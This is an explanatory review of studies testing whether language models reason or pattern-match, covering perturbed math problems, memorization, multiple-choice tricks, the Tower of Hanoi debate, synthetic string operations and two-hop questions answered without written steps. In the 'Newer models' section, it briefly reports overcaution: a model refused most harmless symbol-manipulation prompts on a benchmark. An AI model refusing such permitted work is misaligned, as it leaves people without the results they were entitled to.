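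Długosz and colleagues also varied the style of the worked examples to find the cause of the drops. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when it had to list the given quantities first, so it may have been mixing up what each number referred to. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, had drops for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All the models tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

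### Irrelevant facts and ambiguous ones

ICLR Blogposts' analysis found that the drop in accuracy from irrelevant statements is statistically significant for every model, so the statistical objections don't explain it. Something about the content of these statements, not their length, misleads models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a control in which adding harmless filler without any digits changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

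One possibility is that the statements are not clearly irrelevant. Apple did not release this part of its data, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rebuilt it in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting statement for each of 945 usable questions, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable solver might take it into account. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the statements truly irrelevant. In one of the rejected statements, officials later ruled that three of a basketball player's baskets were two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change his score.

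On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 screened questions, it fell by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This held for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen by more than 30 points in the original study, so improvements in models since 2024 can't explain the difference.

However, the screening may have made the test too easy. If one language model can tell that a statement is irrelevant, others probably can too, so the filter may have removed the distractors that fool models along with the ambiguous ones. A second model judge kept 36% of the statements, compared with 12% for the first, and the two often disagreed. Drops were indistinguishable from zero under either judge, but human judges would be a better check.

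The examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues published include both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. One asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The models left out the donated items, which is a defensible reading of an odd question. Another asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview used last year's prices, which no reasonable reading of the question supports.

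Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on their questions. They assert that a new name would not confuse a grade-school student who understood the mathematics. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many students would subtract the five small kiwis. A student who expects every number in a school problem to matter might well do so.

### Newer models on altered problems

The best recent models do well on these questions. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right with new names and numbers and 94.3% with an added clause. Gemini scored 78.2% and 56.3% on the same two sets at high reasoning effort, but 26.4% and 10.5% at minimal effort. Claude Opus 4.6 got 75.7% without the added clause and 85.5% with it. Something in the setup probably lowered Claude's score, since the added clause should make the questions harder and GPT-4o had reached 94.9% without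 it two years earlier.

Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the format of competition problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but largely because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Gemini scored 99% on problems from a 2024 competition when the text wound back and forth horizontally and 65% when it wound vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the lower score must have come from trouble reading the problem.

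Smaller reasoning models are still easy to distract. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali word problems with distracting facts. Models trained to reason lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. Qwen 2.5 3B, a non-reasoning model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems.

High accuracy on altered problems doesn't prove that a model computes the expected steps. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, and a model trained on many two-rate phone bills could learn a recipe that works for any prices. A pattern matcher as Chang and colleagues define it can also handle new combinations if the training data cover them. Even a solver with a sound method might not calculate the $6 and the $25. It could charge all 60 minutes at $0.50, which gives $30, and add $0.10 for each of the first 10.

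### Memorized questions and questions that give themselves away

A model may do well on a test question because it saw that question in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as reproducing a known sequence of tokens almost exactly, which usually helps only if the question's wording has barely changed. Test questions spread easily, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traces copies in web text to online quizzes and newer benchmarks that reuse them, as happened with GSM8K, and to blogs and papers that quote them as examples.

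Memorization and shortcuts can both make accuracy fall when a problem's wording changes, but they affect new questions differently. A model that has memorized a question fails on a new one, while a model that has learned a cue can still succeed if the new question contains that cue.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) separated shortcuts from memorisation by using newly written questions. The task gives a model two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, an older benchmark of this kind, a word such as "never" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, so a model can guess the answer without understanding either sentence. A later benchmark, ANLI, has fewer such cues because its writers had to come up with questions that fooled strong models.

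The researchers deleted all the nouns and measured how much of a model's above-chance performance remained:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (original score − chance)

Chance accuracy is one in three, so a model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps about 47% of its accuracy above chance. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. MNLI has been online for years, so the models might have memorized it.

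To rule out memory of the test as the explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items, mostly from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Fourteen volunteers labeled them without knowing the intended answers. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items, although they could not have seen any of the items before. When the researchers instead removed the small grammatical words that carry the cues, the advantage reversed. Shortcuts, not memory of the test, explain both results.

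They also searched the public training data of one model family and found the first sentences of ANLI items far more often than those of MNLI items (about 72% for the first round of ANLI, against 21% for MNLI). Yet models handled missing nouns worse on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both benchmarks, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but this result comes from one model and 400 items per task.

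These are language tasks, so they don't establish how much GSM8K scores depend on memorization. Other evidence on memorization is mixed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, lowered six models' scores by 7 points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. But *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) found that models did worse on memorized questions than on others, the opposite of what you would expect if memorization inflated their scores.

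A more direct check for mathematics is to keep the story but ask for a different quantity, as *ReverseMath* (2026) does with pairs of problems. For example, the phone problem could give the bill as $31 and ask how long the call lasted. Having memorized the original answer, 31, would not help, although the new problem may be harder because it requires working backward.

### "None of the other answers"

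In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. They left the questions themselves unchanged. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% of its original level. Their earlier preprint, *None of the Others* (2025), gives each model's scores on MMLU in English.

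| Model | Original options | With "None of the other answers" |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

They argue that a model can no longer match the question to a familiar answer and has to rule out every other option. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, had the smallest relative drops.

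The change doesn't block recall as completely as they suggest. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Texas and offers Houston, Dallas, El Paso and "None of the other answers". Someone who remembers that the capital is Austin only has to notice that it isn't listed. The change stops a model from recognizing the right answer among the options, but the model can still pass by recalling a memorized fact and comparing it with the list.

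GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is also well below the 25% it would get by guessing. A model that had only lost its memorized answer should do no worse than chance, so this one must have been avoiding "none of the others", perhaps because that option is seldom correct in real exams, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out. Part of the drop therefore comes from a habit of avoiding that option.

To look for memorization, they also used a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. The average drop was 57% on the public MMLU and 50% on the private set. In the preprint, they treat this gap and the small differences between original and translated questions as signs that models had been exposed to the test. In the 2026 version, they more cautiously describe the effect of translation as minimal and the evidence of exposure as partial. Neither version includes human test-takers, who may also find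 it harder to reject three wrong options than to pick out a right one.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In all these tests, researchers infer a model's method from its accuracy. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their method as well. They used 480 puzzles built around simple concepts such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each color, and had to give both the new grid and the rule in words.

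OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fit the examples without capturing the intended idea. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the values that appear least often. This gave the right answer only because of which digits happened to represent which colors. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that people can trust these models only if their correct answers have sound reasons behind them.

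The human comparison is incomplete. People saw pictures while the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would find similar rules. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids, and they had no human rules for incorrect grids.

A written rule may also differ from the computation that produced the grid. Beger and colleagues found that the rule and the grid were consistent in more than 90% of the cases they checked, but this doesn't show that the model used the rule. When they ran a subset of the puzzles three times, only a little over half of the rules received the same classification every time.

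Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run code, it got 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles.

In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the ten digits in a related set of puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the model was probably relying on the familiar digits or their numerical order. Beger and colleagues cite studies of letter puzzles, such as working out what "ijk" becomes if "abc" becomes "abd", in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that did not affect people's performance.

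An unintended rule is not necessarily a shortcut that skips steps. Claude's rule required counting, sorting and selecting, which is more work than picking the middle color. If Claude carried out those operations, it broke the problem into steps, but those steps would fail if someone renumbered the colors.

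## The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles given to reasoning models

School word problems take only a few steps, so they are a poor test of how long a model can work without making a mistake. Puzzles are better because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four puzzles to the reasoning models of early 2025. Several of these researchers had also written *GSM-Symbolic*. They reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles reached a certain size, and the paper set off a public argument about whether these models reason at all.

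Puzzles also make it less likely that a model has already seen the questions. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, while models scored lower. One explanation is that the models had trained on the older questions.

### Four puzzles and how they grow

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to get the stack to the third peg by moving one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't go to the third peg until the other n − 1 disks are all on the middle one, and afterward those disks have to move again to get back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

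T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

Let T(n) be the minimum number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks. The n − 1 smaller disks have to be moved off the largest disk before it can move, then back onto it afterward, so T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. Adding 1 to both sides of the equation gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1), so T(n) + 1 doubles with every added disk, and T(n) = 2^n − 1. Eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. In the other puzzles, the number of moves grows more slowly.

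| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs |
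| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

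On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, both kinds scored zero. This pattern held when both kinds could use the same total number of tokens and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The chains of thought also changed with difficulty. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the correct solution usually came late, after several wrong ones. With eight or more disks, the chains contained no correct solutions. The chains got longer as the puzzles got harder, but became shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models had most of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities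 that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely repeated objection is that the models could have continued but stopped to save space. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, quotes a model that stopped partway through its list of moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that accepts only complete lists would count that as a failure to reason.

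The output limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, however. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, so 255 moves take about 2,550, and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before this limit and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of the 1,023 with ten. Stopping early can't explain these errors, because it only leaves the list of moves unfinished.

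Later experiments also count against the objection. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the puzzle in short stages, each starting where the last one ended, so that it never had to write a long answer. In ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

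The shrinking chains are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues attribute them to a limit on how well reasoning scales with difficulty, while Lawsen attributes them to a choice to keep answers short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found the same drop in tokens with Gemini, but not when two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. The two copies still wrote at length on the hardest puzzles, yet they did worse than one copy and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without progress, so longer chains alone would not have prevented the collapse.

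### River crossings that nobody could solve

Lawsen's most damaging point is that the original experiment included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The experiment scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure, including any that correctly called the puzzle impossible.

Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases. They argue that the finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and made their first mistake as early as the fourth crossing. This argument may apply only to the models they tested. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, a case with very few valid solutions.

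Gemini also solved crossings with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The solver needs to find only one simple routine, in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back. Repeating it gets everyone across in 197 trips without ever separating an actor from their agent. Gemini kept this up for almost 200 moves, so a long answer is not enough to make a model fail.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing was hard for the models they tested because the web contains few large examples of it. If so, the models were relying on solutions they had seen. But the researchers had no access to the training data, and River Crossing, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, also requires some search.

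### Many easy moves

The number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, as Lawsen also points out. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but almost no planning. On every other move, you shift the smallest disk one peg in the same direction, returning to the first peg after the last. In between, you make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Blocks World has shorter solutions, but finding the shortest one is computationally hard. The original prompt asked for the shortest solution even though the grader accepted any valid one.

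The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi could therefore come from occasional mistakes in an easy procedure. A solver that gets 99% of its moves right would finish a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time and a 255-move puzzle only 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disks labeled in random order, which stops a model from copying a memorized list. Accuracy fell with the number of moves about as expected if random errors accumulate.

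Shojaee and colleagues object that random sampling did not cause the collapse. A model normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, it still collapsed at eight disks, though it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with sampling. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but not slips in general, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

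A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's figures, though. If Claude made its first mistake around move 45 with eight disks, it was getting about one in 45 moves wrong. At that rate, it would have finished the 31-move puzzle with five disks only half the time, but its accuracy there was nearly perfect. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable. The model may have written out and checked several solutions to the small puzzle but written a large one straight through. Lawsen notes that with many disks, models tend to go straight to the final list of moves. That would also help explain why the chains got shorter.

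Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, praised the Apple paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* on BLOG@CACM, but conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He argued that reliability matters because people use computers precisely for tasks they would get wrong by hand.

### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues also put the standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy did not improve. They found this surprising because following a method should be easier than discovering one. But the procedure is a common programming exercise, so the models may have already learned it in training, in which case the prompt added no information.

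To answer this objection, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no improvement. However, the procedure they supplied for that puzzle is a backtracking search, in which the solver tries each possible move, sees where it leads and goes back if it leads nowhere. The procedure doesn't specify which moves to make, so the solver still has to do most of the work of finding a solution. The Hanoi result is better evidence about how well models follow instructions, although even there the model has to keep track of a long series of nested calls.

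Lawsen instead asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, but the program is short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 almost always wrote it correctly in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise comparison. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this is like letting a student use software on an exam about integration. The program probably appears many times in the training data, so the models may be able to write it from recall alone.

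Problems without a textbook program are more informative. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuits that pass results through many layers of operations. On the deepest circuits, the models got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could write and run code. They could evidently write a correct program for a circuit but could not reliably carry out its steps themselves. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long puzzles to execution, and found that models needed to split the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into smaller tasks to stay reliable.

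With enough support, a language model can follow a long procedure exactly. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that turns any message into a short string of digits used to identify it. Each of MD5's 64 rounds changes four large numbers that the next round needs, so one wrong digit makes the final result wrong. The model called a tool three times in every round and copied the numbers from one call to the next. In the most demanding version, a second language model did the arithmetic in place of the tools, and the two models still completed the whole procedure correctly. Each call gave the model a small, well-defined job, so it didn't have to work through the whole procedure in one long answer.

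*The Illusion of Thinking* still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred simple, dependent moves, even when they had enough room and the procedure was in front of them. This is a real weakness, similar to GPT-3's trouble multiplying long numbers, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't show that the models lacked the procedure, and the river-crossing results don't establish a general limit on their ability to plan.

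### Do models from GPT-5.5 on still collapse?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in how developers had trained older models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". He also thought the results were worth revisiting. The article doesn't identify the quirk or give any scores.

No published work seems to test his claim on Apple's puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, but the OpenAI model it lists is GPT-5 Pro, which came before GPT-5.5. The claim is plausible because GPT-5.5 got every product right in sanand0's informal multiplication test, and long multiplication also requires many dependent steps.

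Subbarao Kambhampati describes the Apple result as showing an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow. He thinks newer models can follow more steps, but that the improvement is uneven and doesn't necessarily mean they have learned the algorithm. He and Bubeck would both expect GPT-5.5 to solve ten disks, and they disagree only about larger sizes and unfamiliar puzzles. A useful test would therefore have to go beyond eight or ten disks. It would give the new models no tools, label the disks in random order and keep adding disks until the models failed or the list of moves no longer fit in the output.

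Google DeepMind has built a broader test of reliability called Humanity's First Exam. According to *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026), it checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly reworded. The test measures the kind of dependability that Marcus has in mind, though it doesn't require long procedures.

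### Letter transformations outside the training data

Apple's researchers could only guess what the models they tested had seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) from Arizona State University avoided that problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own. They taught language models two operations on strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end.

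In one item, the model must apply F1 and then F2 to the string APPL. F1 turns A into N, P into C and L into Y, which gives the intermediate string NCCY, and F2 turns that into CCYN. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer. They scored 100% on the combinations of operations they had trained on. The table shows their results on new combinations, including some that use a third operation, F3, which reverses the string.

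| Trained on | Tested on | Correct intermediate strings | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F3, F3 F2 and F2 F2 | F3 F3 | 100% | 9.19% |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the models got the right answer from the wrong steps. If you apply F2 to APPL and then F1, you get PPLA and then CCYN. The models wrote NCCY, as they would have in training, and then CCYN. The answer is correct only because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Order does matter for F2 and F3, and following the steps from training produced no correct answers there.

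The first row has the opposite pattern, with correct steps but wrong answers. The models wrote PPLA correctly and then apparently applied F1 when the item called for F2. The few correct answers were coincidences, because the two operations give the same result for some strings. For example, both turn ANAN into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property, which would account for the reported 0.01%.

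Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models copied familiar patterns without learning what the operations mean. But the training data in the first row allowed a simpler rule. It had only two operations in three combinations, and F1 always followed F2. A model could therefore learn to apply F1 after F2, whatever the second symbol was, and make no mistakes in training. Some of the harder tests used an operation that never appeared in training. A model that has never seen F2 cannot know what it does, so a score of zero on those tests is weak evidence about its reasoning.

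#### Changing the length and the format

Models trained only on four-letter strings got every four-letter item right and every item with two, three, five or six letters wrong. They added or dropped letters to match the length in their training data. Part of this failure came from how the researchers fed in that data. Performance on new lengths improved when they packed the text into segments that gave the models a range of effective lengths to train on.

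They also corrupted the questions by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols, and accuracy fell steadily as the corruption increased. Inserting a meaningless symbol lowered accuracy the most. But deleting a letter changes the problem itself. If APPL becomes APL, the solver has to either guess the missing letter or work on a three-letter string, which repeats the length test.

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem that limits how badly a model can do on new data:

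test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

B is the largest possible error on one item, and Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The bound is only an upper limit, so error need not rise when the questions change. When training has only four-letter strings and the test has only five-letter ones, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, even though the error can never exceed B.

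#### Do the results apply to large models?

The researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern at every size. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On new combinations of the operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on items with exactly two operations, they almost always failed when an item had one or three. These results address a common objection to this kind of study, that small models trained from scratch on one artificial task may behave differently from large ones trained on much of the web.

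This answers the objection about size better than the one about prior knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the two larger models gave random answers because they had no definitions of F1 and F2. Fine-tuning then used thousands of examples with a fixed number of steps, which could train even a capable model to write that many steps every time. A fairer test would explain both operations in plain English and ask the model to combine them without seeing any examples.

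The study also found that models handled a new combination after a tiny amount of extra training, with the new items making up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the models extending the range of familiar patterns. It could equally mean that the models had learned the operations separately and needed only a few examples to combine them in a new way.

In the paper's everyday example, a Gemini model wrote that 1776 was a leap year and, in the next sentence, that the United States was founded in a normal year. But when The Decoder tried the same question in 2025 for *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly.

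### What proofs of open problems change

In May 2026, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Later in the year, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI each produced a proof that settled VP versus VNP, a question from the 1970s about which algebraic expressions take too many steps to compute. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the two proofs in December. These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data, because the proofs did not exist before the AI systems produced them.

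The published proofs don't refute every version of the pattern-matching thesis. The learner that Chang and colleagues defined could answer questions it had never seen by swapping familiar pieces, and Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" also allows a model to combine known steps into something new. A new proof may contain many familiar steps. But these accounts now have much more to explain, because combining the steps has to produce long arguments that are coherent from beginning to end. At some point, a process that reliably chooses and combines the right steps is hard to distinguish from reasoning. Only evidence from inside the network could show how the steps were chosen, and the published proofs contain no such evidence.

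Solving an open problem also doesn't show that a model is reliable. A model can try many approaches, abandon most of them and correct its mistakes before writing the final proof. If it has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and a proof checker could identify it. Kambhampati points out that many successful AI systems rely on ordinary software to guide and check the model. Bubeck says that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without a proof checker, which makes it better evidence of sustained reasoning. But a single success doesn't show how often the model fails, which puzzle tests measure.

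A company that uses a model to process thousands of invoices needs it to follow the same procedure correctly every time, often with nobody checking the result. That is closer to what Apple's puzzles test than to what a mathematician looking for one proof needs. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should "be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not people call that reasoning.

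## Questions answered without any written steps

The models in the puzzle tests could write without a length limit before answering. Researchers can also require an immediate answer. Any intermediate result then has to be in the activations, if the model computes one. Two-hop questions suit this test because they are the shortest problems with an intermediate result.

A model can reach the right answer through a shortcut, and from 2022 on researchers found better ways to rule that out. Over the same years, models became much better at answering without writing out any steps. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, could solve fairly hard contest mathematics this way.

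### The compositionality gap

A model that gets a two-hop question wrong may not know one of the facts. In work first released in 2022, Press and colleagues proposed a measure called the compositionality gap, which is calculated only over questions whose two facts the model knows. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe it as the fraction of two-hop questions for which a model knows both underlying facts but fails to combine them.

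As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and researchers separately ask it which state each city is in and what that state's capital is.

| The two separate facts | The two-hop question | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | 36 |
| Both right | Wrong | 24 |
| At least one wrong | Right | 5 |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 35 |

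The model recalls both facts for 60 questions but fails to combine them in 24, so the gap is 24 / 60 = 40%. Its accuracy on the two-hop questions is 41%, which understates the model's ability to combine facts because most of its failures come from missing knowledge.

In five of the 40 questions in which the model lacked the city's state or that state's capital, it still named the right capital (third row). It must have guessed or gone straight from the city to the answer. If it can also get one in eight of the other 60 questions right without combining the two facts, then some of its 36 correct answers there did not come from combining them. Correcting for this raises the gap to about 46%.

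Press and colleagues found a sizable gap in several models. But a correction like the one above assumes that shortcuts are equally common whether or not the model has learned the facts, and they are probably more common when it has. Famous cities appear in more documents, from which the model learns both the separate facts and the direct link.

### Why real facts make a poor test

Most questions about real facts allow the same shortcut as the one about Dallas. Balesni and colleagues give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model could answer Yoko Ono without first identifying the performer as John Lennon, because many articles about the song mention her and the word "spouse" narrows the choice to people.

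One remedy is to remove every question whose first and last items appear together in the training text, including the Dallas question. In the remaining questions, the middle item is the most likely connection between the first and last.

This is hard to do well in practice. Outsiders can't search the training text of most leading models, and even an open collection is enormous and full of alternative spellings, nicknames and translations. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues as evidence that memorization explains most, but not all, of the correct answers models give without written steps. They add that filtering at this scale is too difficult to allow strong conclusions about how much memorization contributes. Two earlier studies, one by Yang's group and one by Berglund and colleagues, also found that accuracy varied a lot between domains, so an average over many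 kinds of question isn't very informative.

### Facts that no document contains

Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, in each of which one person is married to another, who was born in some city. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Nothing on the web links this Russ to Showing, so a model can connect them only through Hay.

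They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two separate facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the middle step written out and once immediately, so that the models could learn to join facts without writing the middle step. For the other 243 chains, the data contained only the separate facts, and the two-hop questions were used as the test. With 30 paraphrases of every item, the training data had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

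The models learned the separate facts and could answer new two-hop questions if they wrote down the middle step. When they had to answer without writing any steps, all four models did no better than chance.

Accuracy can hide partial progress, because a model might make the right city more likely without making it the top choice. So the researchers also looked at the probabilities that Llama and Qwen assigned. Throughout training, both models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city drawn at random from the other test answers, which means they had learned nothing usable about where Russ's spouse was born.

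#### Two attempts at a repair

One possible cause is the order in which the network stores facts, since a forward pass goes through the layers only once. If Russ's marriage is stored in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the network retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. But facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, so this could explain an accuracy of around 50% but not an accuracy at chance. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation anyway by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones. Accuracy without written steps did not improve. The procedure also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, but not by enough to explain the failure.

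They then added a training signal that rewarded the network for having the bridge entity in its activations at the tenth of its 32 layers. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. Bai and colleagues had used a similar signal, for the running total in each column, to teach a small network to multiply. The results may differ because running totals follow a rule, whereas only a single stored fact connects Russ to Hay. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that their signal encouraged the network to find Hay but not to use it.

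#### When the models succeed

The models did better than chance when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document, but the evidence that they combined the facts is weaker than it seems. If "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" always appear together, the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing, which the invented facts were supposed to rule out. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, though they count the result as a success at latent reasoning.

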